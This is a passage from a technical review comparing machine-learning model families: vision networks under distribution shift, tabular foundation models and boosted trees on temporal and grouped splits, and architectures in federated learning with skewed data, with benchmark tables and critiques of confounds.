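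In *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification*, Graemer and Di Caprio (2026) measured the effects of architecture and pretraining separately. The task was to identify the type of a single cell from a microscope image in the LIVECell dataset. Fiore and colleagues had earlier found a large advantage for convolutional networks on this dataset and attributed it to the networks' focus on local detail. Graemer and Di Caprio trained one network from each family both from scratch and after pretraining, with three random seeds each. Their main measure was macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over classes, so rare cell types count as much as common ones.

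| Network | Macro-F1 from scratch | Macro-F1 with pretraining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B5 (convolutional) | 85.1 | 89.3 | 4.3 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 84.8 | 88.2 | 3.4 |

The best transformer in the benchmark, ViT-S/8, reached 89.2 with pretraining, 0.1 points below EfficientNet-B5. The two families were also nearly equal when trained from scratch. Pretraining also mattered more than size. The small EfficientNet-B0 with pretraining was 2.0 points more accurate than the much larger B5 without it. Training the early layers of one transformer much more slowly than the later ones, as its designers recommend for photographs, lowered its accuracy by half a point, which is more than the difference between the best two networks.

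The benchmark barely tests shift, because the test photographs come from the same dataset as the labelled images used to train every network. Graemer and Di Caprio did keep all cells from one photograph together, which avoids the near-copies that affected the early wildlife dataset. The result is good evidence that unequal pretraining can create a false difference between families, but not evidence of how either family would perform on images from a new laboratory or microscope.

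### Augmentation, size, input preparation and classes

Other differences between experiments can also have effects larger than the lead they are supposed to explain. The next table gives effects measured in comparisons by Bai and colleagues and by Pinto and colleagues, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Factor | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | ResNet-50 with RandAug and Mixup | +3.0 on ImageNet-A, +2.4 on Stylized ImageNet |
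| Model size | ResNet-101 in place of ResNet-50 | +8.8 on ImageNet-A, +2.4 on Stylized ImageNet |
| Training length and regularisation | DeiT-S with its full 300-pass recipe in place of the 100-pass one | +7.0 on ImageNet-A, +2.1 on Stylized ImageNet |
| Preparation of the input images | Four BiT networks with a second preprocessing method | +15.9 to +26.0 on ImageNet-A, −0.9 to +3.1 on ImageNet-R |

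Augmentation has its largest effect when it resembles the test. Bai and colleagues attacked DeiT-S and ResNet-50 by pasting small textured patches onto images. DeiT-S classified 47.7% of the images correctly, against 19.7% for ResNet-50. DeiT's training recipe includes CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix raised its accuracy to 49.1%, slightly above that of DeiT-S.

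Changing the preprocessing method raised one large BiT network's accuracy from 27.1% to 53.1% on ImageNet-A, but by only 6 points on ImageNet. Preprocessing includes other steps besides setting the resolution, such as cropping, so these figures do not isolate the effect of resolution. Because preprocessing can affect accuracy this much, a comparison of two networks on ImageNet-A is hard to interpret unless both receive images in the same form or each receives them in the form that suits it best.

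Patch size can also affect a transformer's accuracy. In the cell benchmark, ViT-S was 0.9 points more accurate with patches of 8 × 8 pixels than with 16 × 16 patches, but needed about four times the computation. Fine detail is evidently useful for cells. In contrast, Wang and colleagues found that larger patches helped their convolutional networks under shift.

The effect of the number of training classes is harder to assess, because ImageNet-21k has both more classes and far more images than standard ImageNet, and none of these comparisons varies one without the other. Gerritz, Dyballa and Zucker (2024), in *Zero-shot generalization across architectures for visual classification*, studied a related question, which is how well networks separate classes missing from their fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned seven pretrained networks to recognise 15 Chinese calligraphers by their brushwork, then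 gave them characters by five others. For each layer, they grouped the network's internal representations into clusters and measured how well the clusters matched the five calligraphers, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). The table gives the score of each network's best layer.

| Network | Type | Accuracy on the 15 known calligraphers | Match for the five new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 95% | 0.62 |
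| ConvNeXt V2 | Convolutional | 99% | 0.63 |
| Swin | Transformer | 98% | 0.62 |
| ViT | Transformer | 98% | 0.70 |
| Pyramid ViT | Transformer | 98% | 0.77 |
| CvT | Hybrid | 99% | 0.67 |
| PoolFormer | Averages neighbouring patches in place of attention | 99% | 0.79 |

Accuracy on the known calligraphers was a poor guide to the score on new ones, and architecture family was not much better. The two convolutional networks scored low, but so did Swin, a transformer, and the network with the highest score did not use attention. With one task and only five new classes, small differences in the table may be due to chance.

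### Shape, texture and background

Zhang and colleagues tested reliance on shape directly, using cue-conflict images. Most of their transformers chose the class of the shape more often than BiT did, and the class of the texture less often. Larger transformers and those with larger patches relied more on shape. When the team restricted each patch's attention to a smaller area at test time, reliance on shape fell. That last result is weak evidence, because the networks had trained with unrestricted attention and the restriction may simply have impaired them.

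Their evidence on backgrounds is also less clear than their conclusion. ImageNet-9 includes objects on backgrounds from their own class and on random backgrounds, and the difference in accuracy measures reliance on background. In one set of their results, DeiT-S lost 6.1 points (from 90.2% to 84.1%) and BiT lost 6.7 (from 83.8% to 77.1%). DeiT-S, the transformer, was much more accurate on both sets but relied on the background almost as much.

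Pinto and colleagues repeated such tests with newer networks, including ConvNeXt and Swin. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows many details from transformers, and Swin is a transformer that restricts attention to small windows of the image.

| Network | Family | Points lost on random backgrounds | Accuracy on cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT (ResNet-50) | Convolutional | 7.0 | 31.1% |
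| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 3.5 | 30.6% |
| ConvNeXt-XL | Convolutional | 2.9 | 37.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 4.3 | 30.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 4.0 | 47.2% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 4.5 | 27.0% |

Reliance on texture and reliance on backgrounds each appear in more than one family of networks. ViT-L/16 handled misleading textures much better than the other models, but the base-sized ViT did no better than the ResNet-50 version of BiT, and Swin-B did worse. The ConvNeXt networks relied least on backgrounds.

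Pinto and colleagues also tested whether attention stops a network from relying on the easiest feature to learn. They trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, with both halves indicating the right answer, and then randomised one half at test time. Every network in both families had learned the digit and largely ignored the photograph. Randomising the photograph left every network at least 95% accurate, while randomising the digit reduced accuracy to about 50%, which is chance.

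Another problem with tests that set shape against texture is that they measure which cue a network prefers, not how well it can use either. A network that is bad at textures will therefore look like one that is good at shapes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) proposes a score that measures the use of shape directly. Each test pairs two images that have the same local textures but show objects of different classes, because the parts are arranged differently. A network passes only if it recognises both, which it cannot do without using the arrangement.

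*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) adds the objection that many of these tests cover only an object's outline. People also use shading and contours inside the object to see its shape, especially from unusual angles. A network could be poor at recognising outlines and still use those other cues.

### Domain contamination

A comparison between families is also misleading if one network has already trained on the style that is supposed to be new in the test, as CLIP has with sketches and paintings. This is called domain contamination, and it can occur even if none of the test images are in the training data.

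Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured how common renditions are in LAION. They labelled 19,000 of its images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous cases, and used most of these to train classifiers that sorted the rest of the dataset. In a version of LAION with 200 million images, at least 7.9% were renditions, or about 16 million. With a less strict classifier setting, the estimate rose to 13.9%. The corresponding figures for the ImageNet training set were 0.4% and 1.2%, so it contains several thousand renditions.

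CLIP trained only on photographs kept 45% of its accuracy on renditions. The share was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, which suggests that adding more photographs would not close the gap. But models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

Several of the standard test sets of renditions also contained at least 5% of images from the wrong domain. The photograph-only model scored 22.0% on the original sets and 17.8% after cleaning, so photographs among the supposed renditions had raised its score by about 4 percentage points. The score could be lower still if the training set contained only clear photographs. The classifier that selected the training images had a target precision of 98%, and a 2% error rate among 57 million images would let in about a million that are not clearly photographs.

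All these models used the same vision transformer, so the experiment does not compare families. Changing the training data made a difference of 22 points on renditions, about four times the lead that Zhang and colleagues reported for transformers. So if a web-trained transformer beats an ImageNet-trained convolutional network on sketches, most of the difference may come from the sketches in its training data rather than from its architecture.

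### What remains once the families have the same data

Pinto and colleagues compared networks that were all pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on standard ImageNet. They used the best training recipe for each network, reasoning that a common recipe may put one type of network at a disadvantage.

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
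|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 million | 85.5% | 75.4% | 62.5% | 52.6% | 48.6% |
| Swin-B | 87 million | 84.7% | 74.7% | 59.6% | 49.7% | 45.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 78.0% | 66.3% | 43.2% | 24.2% | 18.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 196 million | 86.3% | 76.8% | 64.6% | 58.2% | 50.1% |
| Swin-L | 195 million | 85.8% | 76.7% | 64.2% | 59.5% | 48.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 million | 84.4% | 74.3% | 61.5% | 47.1% | 46.0% |

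ConvNeXt-B was more accurate than Swin-B on every shifted set, by 0.7 to 3.6 points, but it was also slightly more accurate on ImageNet. The larger versions were within 1.3 points of each other, and Swin-L was more accurate on ImageNet-A. Swin-B and ViT-B/16, both transformers, differed by up to 27 points, although unsuitable preprocessing for ViT-B/16 may explain part of the gap. The label "transformer" therefore seems too broad to predict accuracy under shift. The searched transformers in the previous section also varied.

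Whether convolutional networks or transformers generalise better may depend on the kind of shift. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) compared ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, with Swin, a transformer trained with a similar recipe, on computer-generated scenes in which one property changed at a time. ConvNeXt was more robust to the change to simulated images and to unusual sizes and poses, while Swin was more robust when part of the object was hidden. Both became more robust with larger networks and more training data. These differences come from artificial scenes and may not carry over to photographs.

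Broader surveys are harder to interpret. In *Out of Distribution Performance of State of Art Vision Model*, Rahman and Lee (2023) tested 58 networks, including MLP-Mixers and hybrids. They downloaded trained weights for most of the networks, so the training recipes differed, although they call the setup unified. On ImageNet-R, the best convolutional network, EfficientNetV2, scored 53.0% and the best transformer, DeiT3, scored 53.6%. The lowest-scoring convolutional network reached 28.6%.

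Some practical results still favour transformers. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) found convolutional networks and transformers competitive overall on photographs from wildlife cameras, with transformers better at new locations. The networks ranked roughly as they do on ImageNet, so the transformers' advantage may reflect higher accuracy in general.

The evidence supports a lead of roughly two to six points for transformers over older ResNets when training recipes and in-distribution accuracy are similar. It doesn't show that attention causes this lead, because convolutional networks with patches, larger filters and fewer normalisation layers overtook DeiT without attention. The difference between ConvNeXt and Swin is too small and too dependent on the shift to predict which will do better on a new shift. There are too few matched comparisons to estimate any effect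 of architecture family for MLP-Mixers and hybrids.

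## Neural networks and decision trees on tables with time order or groups

Tabular foundation models, which are transformers pretrained on many tables, perform best on IID tables. Models trained on the table itself often outperform them when the test rows come from later dates or new groups. Dataset size explains most of this change in ranking for time-ordered tables but not for grouped ones.

### Temporal and grouped splits

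Each row of a table is one example, such as a loan or a hospital visit, and each column is a feature. Rows are often not IID because prices, policies or habits change over time, or because several rows come from the same patient, firm or machine. A random split accounts for neither problem. In a temporal split, every test row is later than all the training rows. A grouped split keeps all rows from a group together, so every test group is new to the model.

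The right split depends on how someone will use the model. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people with the same table of transactions. Alice looks for fraud among past transactions, so a random split suits her. Bob wants to stop new fraud as it happens, so he needs a temporal split, because a random split would overestimate the accuracy of models that exploit information he would not yet have.

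An example shows how such leakage works with groups. Suppose a clinic wants to detect a disease from voice recordings, and half of its patients have the disease. Model A has only learned to recognise speakers. It repeats the diagnosis of any speaker in its training data and guesses for everyone else. Model B uses a real symptom and is right 75% of the time. Suppose also that each patient made k recordings and a random split puts each recording in the test set with probability 1/3. Model A's expected accuracy is then 1 − ½(1/3)^(k−1).

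| Recordings per patient | Model A, random split | Model A, grouped split | Model B, either split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 83.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 94.4% | 50% | 75% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 50% | 75% |

With two or more recordings per patient, the random split favours model A, which is useless for new patients. Time order causes a similar problem. If the training data include Monday's and Wednesday's sales, a model can estimate Tuesday's by interpolating between them, but it cannot estimate next month's sales this way.

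Purucker and colleagues tested six models on two grouped datasets, using both random and grouped splits. On musk, a molecular dataset, the random split made the task so easy that almost every model had zero error. Kendall's tau between the rankings from the two splits was 0.60 on musk and 0.49 on a dataset of algorithm running times, so the random split put roughly a fifth to a quarter of model pairs in the wrong order.

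### Three kinds of model for tables

A decision tree sorts rows into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether income is above 30,000, and gives every row in a group the same prediction. Gradient boosting adds small trees one at a time, each fitted to the remaining errors. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used versions.

Other researchers train a neural network on each table. RealMLP is a multilayer perceptron, and TabM combines the predictions of several. TabR and ModernNCA instead predict by looking up similar training rows.

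Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, can make predictions for a new table without updating their weights. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) explains that developers pretrain a transformer once, typically on millions of synthetic tables. A user then supplies the labelled rows of a new table as context, together with the rows to predict. The computation required for attention grows with the square of the number of context rows.

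Pretraining usually resembles an IID task. *FTFM* (2026), for example, sampled rows uniformly from real tables and split them into context rows and test rows. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) argues that these models get most of their inductive bias (their preference for some patterns over others) from synthetic pretraining tasks. A model pretrained only on random splits might therefore generalise poorly to new groups or later dates.

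### The BeyondArena benchmark

Purucker and colleagues examined 1,128 datasets for their benchmark, BeyondArena, and kept 142. They split each dataset to match its original use, resulting in 103 IID, 21 temporal and 18 grouped datasets. Training sets range from about 100 rows to a million.

They compared three foundation models (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT) with eight other models: the three boosted-tree methods, two kinds of random forest, RealMLP, TabM and a linear model. The foundation models ran without tuning. Each of the others ran with default settings, with the best of 25 random settings, and as an ensemble of tuned versions, making 27 entries in total.

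The benchmark uses Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. Over all 142 datasets, the RealMLP ensemble scored 1283, TabPFN-2.6 1224, the CatBoost ensemble 1208 and TabICLv2 1205. The next table shows which entry had the best average rank on different kinds of dataset.

| Datasets | Number | Best average rank | Pairs of entries that differ significantly |
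|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 103 | TabICLv2 | 75.5% |
| Temporal | 21 | RealMLP ensemble | 43.9% |
| Grouped | 18 | RealMLP ensemble | 5.1% |
| Up to 1,000 training rows | 52 | TabICLv2 | 46.4% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 38 | TabPFN-2.6 | 61.0% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 30 | RealMLP ensemble | 55.8% |
| More than 100,000 | 22 | RealMLP ensemble | 55.8% |

Another neural network replaced the foundation models at the top of the ranking. Boosted trees, in the form of the CatBoost ensemble, came first only on tables with a categorical column of more than 50 distinct values.

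RealMLP's lead on grouped data is uncertain. Only 18 of the 351 pairs of entries differ significantly on this data, so RealMLP does not differ significantly from at least eight of the 26 other entries. Members of the team helped develop RealMLP, TabICLv2 and TabPFN, so they have interests on both sides of the comparison.

### Dataset size or type of split?

Twelve of the 21 temporal datasets (57%) have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the other datasets. Large tables are difficult for foundation models. TabPFN-2.6 and TabDPT did not run on them, so the benchmark used a default random forest's results instead. TabICLv2 and the newer TabPFN-3 ran on them but fell far behind.

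To separate the effect of dataset size from that of the type of split, Purucker and colleagues fitted a regression to the rank of the best foundation model on each dataset. They added TabPFN-3, bringing the total to 28 entries, and excluded the filled-in results. The table shows how many places the best foundation model drops in the ranking.

| Property of the dataset | Places lost, property considered alone | Places lost, other properties held fixed | 95% confidence interval for the latter |
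|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 training rows | 9.3 | 8.0 | 4.7 to 11.3 |
| Grouped split | 6.4 | 5.9 | 3.2 to 8.7 |
| Temporal split | 3.8 | 0.2 | −2.8 to 3.1 |

The effect of temporal splits almost disappears once the regression accounts for dataset size. However, a loss of about three places is still within the confidence interval, and only nine temporal datasets have 100,000 training rows or fewer. The effect of grouped splits hardly changes and is still 5.6 places among datasets of up to 100,000 rows. *Beyond IID* states in its abstract that traditional models dominate on non-IID data in general, but the regression supports this only for grouped data.

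### Time splits in earlier work

*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) summarises several earlier benchmarks, which gave different results on which model family performs best under shift. On TableShift, with 15 yes-or-no tasks, methods designed for shift did not consistently beat boosted trees. On WhyShift, with five datasets, boosted trees outperformed other methods but still had a gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance. On Wild-Tab, with three large regression datasets, boosted trees had no advantage over ordinary multilayer perceptrons.

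On TabReD, a set of industrial tables with temporal splits, multilayer perceptrons were fairly robust, but networks that look up similar rows did much worse than they did on shuffled versions of the same data. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, traced part of the loss to how TabReD divides the data from before the test period. It keeps the newest of these rows for validation, which decides when training stops, so the models never train on the rows closest to the test period.

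Cai and Ye changed one part of this procedure at a time for three networks. Training on rows up to the start of the test period improved the networks' scores by 1.62% on average, and by 2.19% for ModernNCA, which looks up similar rows. Using validation rows that were further from the training period, and so more like the test rows, added 0.59%. These are relative changes in the benchmark's scores, not percentage points of accuracy.

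Their recommended split therefore trains on the newest rows and validates on the oldest. This assumes that data change about as much going backwards in time as going forwards. Across 11 models, it improved scores by 2.18% on average. A random split improved them about as much (2.17%), but results varied much more between runs. The test rows were later than both the training and validation rows, so the random split did not expose the models to data from the test period.

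The new split helped networks and trees about equally. The average gain, calculated from Cai and Ye's results, was about 2.2% for both the eight networks and the three boosted-tree methods. CatBoost and XGBoost had the best average ranks under the new split. This does not contradict BeyondArena, because Cai and Ye did not test RealMLP.

They also found that a multilayer perceptron's internal representations lost most of the yearly and weekly patterns in the data. To restore these patterns, they converted each timestamp t into the values sin(2πkt/T) and cos(2πkt/T), where T is a year, month, week or day and k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and optionally added a linear trend. This improved the multilayer perceptron by 1.31% and ModernNCA by 0.30%, but a network with its own encoding of numbers gained only 0.01%. Supplying the timestamp as a single number made results slightly worse.

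Old rows can also cause errors in foundation models that receive only part of a table as context. The rows most similar to a test row may be so old that their labels no longer apply. *TabDivER* (2026) selects more varied rows instead. On six TabReD datasets, this raised TabPFN-v2's accuracy from 84.4% to 85.0% but lowered TabICL's from 86.0% to 85.6%, so varied context does not reliably help.

### Missing information about groups

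The foundation models lose on grouped data partly because of the benchmark's design. In some grouped datasets, each row has its own label, such as the outcome for one patient at a new hospital. For these datasets, BeyondArena deletes the column that identifies the group, which in this example is the hospital. Tuned models still benefit from the groups because the benchmark chooses their settings by testing them on held-out groups. The foundation models skip this step, so they aren't given any information about which rows belong together.

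Purucker and colleagues found that TabPFN-2.6 performed substantially better without their preprocessing of grouped data, and they acknowledge that the benchmark underrates it. In *TabPFN-3.5*, Prior Labs (2026) restored the deleted column for several foundation models. The table gives these models' Elo scores on grouped datasets of up to 100,000 rows.

| Model | Without group identifier | With group identifier |
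|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 1139 | 1176 |
| TabFM | 1167 | 1187 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1240 | 1288 |

Supplying the identifier moved TabPFN-3.5 from sixth place to first, or from ninth to fourth with large datasets included. An identifier cannot reveal the answers for a new hospital, but it probably helps a model separate patterns within one hospital from patterns that hold across hospitals. The gains may be slightly overstated, because Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, tried several ways of supplying the identifier and kept the best for each model. BeyondArena also has only 14 grouped datasets of this size.

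### Pretraining on tables that change

Helli and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of pretraining. They pretrained two versions of TabPFN, each on about 31 million synthetic tables generated by structural causal models, which compute each variable from its causes plus random noise. For the ordinary version, the causal links stayed fixed within a table. For the drift-resilient version, a second causal model changed the strength of some links over time.

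On eight synthetic test datasets, the drift-resilient version reached 75.4% OOD accuracy, against 66.5% for its strongest competitor. On ten real datasets with temporal shift, its lead was smaller, at 73.6% to 71.2%. Its OOD AUC on the real datasets (the probability that a model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one) was 0.822, against 0.820 for the ordinary version. Real changes over time may differ too much from the simulated ones for this pretraining to help more.

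The ordinary version of TabPFN also beat CatBoost, which had an OOD AUC of 0.796. A foundation model pretrained on stationary tables can therefore still outperform boosted trees under temporal shift. The datasets were small because TabPFN required it, which is consistent with the finding that dataset size explains most of the reversal on temporal data.

The evidence for pretraining on grouped tables is weaker. For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs added synthetic tables whose test rows come from a different group than the training rows. The model scored about 100 Elo points higher than TabPFN-3 on grouped datasets of up to 100,000 rows. But Prior Labs also doubled the width of the main transformer and changed how the model encodes numbers. The model gained 235 points on TabArena, a benchmark of IID tables, so its gain on grouped data may come from general improvements rather than the added tables.

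### Separating architecture, pretraining and size

Table size is the best-supported explanation for the results on temporal data. For grouped data, missing information about the groups explains part of the loss, and IID pretraining may explain more. None of these experiments isolates the effect of architecture. TabICLv2 and RealMLP differ in architecture, but also in pretraining and in whether they are tuned on the table. Unequal pretraining similarly confounded early comparisons of image networks. Table size is also partly tied to architecture, because attention's computational demands limit how many rows a transformer can use.

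The following experiments would separate the explanations.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | Train on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 rows of the same temporal table, with fixed test rows | Foundation models lead on small samples and lose their lead on large ones |
| Type of split | Test all models on the same tables with random and grouped splits | Foundation models lose places only with grouped splits |
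| IID pretraining | Pretrain one architecture on equal numbers of synthetic tables, with and without groups | The version pretrained with groups does better on new groups but not on IID data |
| Missing group information | Give every model the group identifier and tune it on held-out groups | The foundation models' disadvantage disappears |
| Architecture | Pretrain different architectures on the same synthetic tables | Their rankings on grouped data still differ when their IID accuracies match |

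Testing the same tables with both splits would also give each model an ID score. BeyondArena ranks models only on the split that suits each table, so a model that ranks low on grouped data could have either a large accuracy gap between the splits or low accuracy under any split. With both scores, researchers could calculate effective robustness for tables as they do for images.

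## Accuracy by model family when training data are split unevenly across devices

When each training device holds two of ten classes, pretrained transformers usually lose one to three percentage points of accuracy compared with pooled training, while ResNet-50 loses 36. Attention probably doesn't explain the difference, because several networks without it do about as well as transformers. Much of the advantage depends on pretraining.

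### Federated averaging and client drift

Federated averaging, or FedAvg, is the standard way to train one model on data that stay on separate devices. It repeats a round of four steps:

1. A server sends the current weights W to all the devices or a random selection of them.
2. Each device k trains its copy on its own data for E steps and ends with weights Wₖ.
3. The devices send back their weights but not their data.
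4. The server replaces W with the average Σ (nₖ/n) Wₖ, where nₖ is the number of examples on device k and n is the total.

If every device took one step using all its data, averaging the resulting models would give the same result as one ordinary training step on the pooled data. But this would require a round of communication for every step, so devices normally take many steps between rounds. After the first step, each device computes its gradient from different weights, and its copy of the model moves towards weights that suit its own data. Researchers call this client drift.

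An example with a single weight w shows why averaging does not undo the drift. Device A's loss is w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0. Device B's loss is 9(w − 10)²/2, which is lowest at w = 10 and rises more steeply. Their average loss is lowest at w = 9. With a step size of 0.1, each step moves device A's weight 10% of the way to its own optimum and device B's weight 90% of the way. The table shows the value of w at which federated averaging settles, however many rounds it runs.

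| Local steps per round | Final w | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 31.6 |
| 10 | 6.1 | 44.2 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 62.2 |

With 50 steps, both devices reach their own optimum before the server averages their models, so the average does not reflect how much more device B's loss increases when its model moves away from its optimum.

A similar conflict arises when devices hold different classes. A device with only cats and dogs can reduce its loss by making "cat" and "dog" more likely for every image, since it has no images of other classes, such as ships, to misclassify. In *Distributed Learning with Selective State Space Models*, Piaseczny, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained very small sequence models and measured how far a device's weights moved in each round. The distance grew almost in proportion to the number of local steps E, roughly as E^0.87.

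### Label, feature and quantity skew

*A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several ways devices' data can differ, three of which are common in experiments on architecture.

| Skew | What differs between devices | How researchers simulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Label skew | The share of each class | Give each device only a few classes, or draw the shares at random |
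| Feature skew | The inputs, such as image style or noise | Give each device one style of image, or add more noise on some devices than on others |
| Quantity skew | The number of examples | Draw the size of each device's dataset at random, above a set minimum |

The random shares usually come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates proportions that add up to one. A larger value of its parameter α makes the shares more even. When Jimenez and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 30 devices, α = 1000 gave every device nearly the same mix of classes, and α = 0.03 left some devices with no examples of several classes.

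They measured label skew with the Hellinger distance between two devices' class shares P and Q:

H(P, Q) = √(½ Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))²), summed over the classes y.

The Hellinger distance between two devices' class shares is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the devices have no class in common. It is 0.45 if one device has 80% cats and 20% dogs and the other has 20% cats and 80% dogs.

The next table gives the accuracy of small networks that they trained with federated averaging at five levels of label skew.

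| Dataset | Pooled | H = 0 | H = 0.25 | H = 0.5 | H = 0.75 | H = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.5% | 66.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 58.9% | 43.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pictures of clothes | 90.9% | 90.7% | 90.4% | 89.9% | 88.2% | 80.4% |
| Physionet, table of heart measurements | 63.7% | 58.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 50.9% | 41.4% |
| Covtype, table of forest types | 95.6% | 95.0% | 92.1% | 84.9% | 77.6% | 59.1% |

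Jimenez and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls noticeably above a distance of 0.5 and more steeply above 0.75. However, they tested only five levels, and a smoothly steepening curve and a pair of thresholds fit the results equally well. On Covtype, accuracy had already fallen by 10 points at 0.5. Still, mild label skew reduced accuracy only slightly on three of the four datasets, so differences between architectures may not show up in an experiment with mild skew.

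Quantity skew had no consistent effect on accuracy. At the highest level of skew, accuracy rose by six points on the heart data and fell by four on Covtype. Feature skew lowered accuracy on the images by at most about one point, but the simulated differences between devices were small. Dividing images among devices by style, as in an experiment described below, can lower accuracy much more.

### The claim that attention protects transformers

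Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) were the first to claim, in *Rethinking Architecture Design for Tackling Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning*, that transformers are less affected by skewed partitions because of self-attention. They divided CIFAR-10 among five devices in three ways. In the IID split, every device has all ten classes. In the moderate split, most devices have four classes. In the hardest split, each device has two classes that no other device has.

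Qu and colleagues used federated averaging to fine-tune pretrained networks on CIFAR-10. ResNet-50 scored 96.5% on the IID split but only 59.7% on the hardest split, while the small vision transformer ViT-S scored about 97% on the hardest split. They argue that convolutional networks rely on local patterns, such as contrast, which vary between devices, while attention combines information from the whole image. This explanation would make sense for hospitals with different scanners, but it fits the CIFAR-10 experiment less well because the devices there hold different classes of images, all recorded in the same way.

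Another training method passes one model from device to device instead of averaging copies. In one test of this method, when ResNet-50 moved from the third device to the fourth, its accuracy on the third device's classes fell from over 98% to under 1%. ViT-S's accuracy stayed at about 98%.

In the most extreme test, each of 45,000 devices held a single image. With federated averaging, ViT-S reached 97.4% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 37.5%. A device with one image takes one step per round, so there is almost no client drift and averaging comes close to ordinary training. Something other than client drift must therefore explain ResNet-50's low accuracy, and its batch normalisation is a likely cause.

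After Qu and colleagues replaced ResNet-50's batch normalisation, the network still scored ten points lower on the hardest split than on the IID one. But as in the comparisons on shifted images, differences other than attention could be responsible.

### Nineteen networks on the same partitions

Pieri, Restom and colleagues (2023), in *Handling Data Heterogeneity via Architectural Design for Federated Visual Recognition*, compared many more designs, using 19 networks pretrained on ImageNet, all but one with 20 to 31 million parameters. They trained each network on similar splits of CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds, with one pass through the local data per round, and averaged the results of three runs.

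The study also included MetaFormers, in addition to the four families introduced earlier. MetaFormers keep the block structure of a transformer, in which a step that mixes information across positions alternates with a small fully connected network. The mixing step can use any operation, including convolution.

The table gives results for 14 of the networks. The last column is the accuracy gap on the hardest split, which can differ by 0.1 from the gap between the rounded accuracies.

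| Network | Family | Pooled | Four classes per device | Two classes per device | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 95.9% | 92.7% | 59.9% | 36.0 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | Convolutional | 97.6% | 95.1% | 80.5% | 17.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 97.2% | 96.6% | 93.5% | 3.7 |
| ViT-S | Transformer | 97.6% | 98.2% | 96.8% | 0.8 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 97.6% | 97.6% | 95.7% | 1.9 |
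| MLP-Mixer | MLP-Mixer | 94.8% | 95.6% | 92.7% | 2.1 |
| gMLP | MLP-Mixer | 96.9% | 97.6% | 96.1% | 0.8 |
| ConvMixer | Hybrid | 97.4% | 94.4% | 74.1% | 23.3 |
| MaxViT | Hybrid | 98.0% | 97.3% | 92.0% | 6.0 |
| CAFormer-S18 | MetaFormer | 98.1% | 98.3% | 97.1% | 1.0 |
| ConvFormer | MetaFormer | 97.9% | 98.0% | 96.8% | 1.2 |
| PoolFormer | MetaFormer | 97.1% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 1.9 |
| RandFormer | MetaFormer | 95.7% | 94.6% | 91.3% | 4.4 |
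| IdentityFormer | MetaFormer | 95.3% | 94.6% | 90.8% | 4.5 |

Accuracy after pooled training is a poor guide to accuracy when data are split unevenly across devices. The networks' accuracies differ by just over three points after pooled training, but by 37 points on the hardest split. EfficientNet-B5 and ViT-S have the same pooled accuracy, yet one loses 16 points more than the other when the data are split.

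ImageNet accuracy does not explain the losses either. Pieri and colleagues describe the networks as roughly equal on ImageNet, although their accuracies range from 76.2% to 84.1%. ResNet-50 has the lowest accuracy, but MLP-Mixer's is almost the same, at 76.4%, and it lost only 2.1 points. EfficientNet-B5 has an accuracy of 83.6% and lost 17.1 points.

The smallest accuracy losses are probably slightly underestimated. Eighteen of the 19 networks scored higher on the IID split than after pooled training, so the pooled models may not have reached their best possible accuracy. Using the IID split as the baseline raises ViT-S's loss from 0.8 to 1.7 points but hardly changes ResNet-50's.

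Convolutional networks lost the most accuracy on average, but their losses ranged from 3.7 to 36.0 points, so knowing that a network is convolutional is not enough to predict how much accuracy it will lose. MLP-Mixers, which do not use attention, lost an average of 1.7 points, about the same as transformers. This contradicts the claim that a network needs attention to avoid large losses.

### Attention, block structure and normalisation

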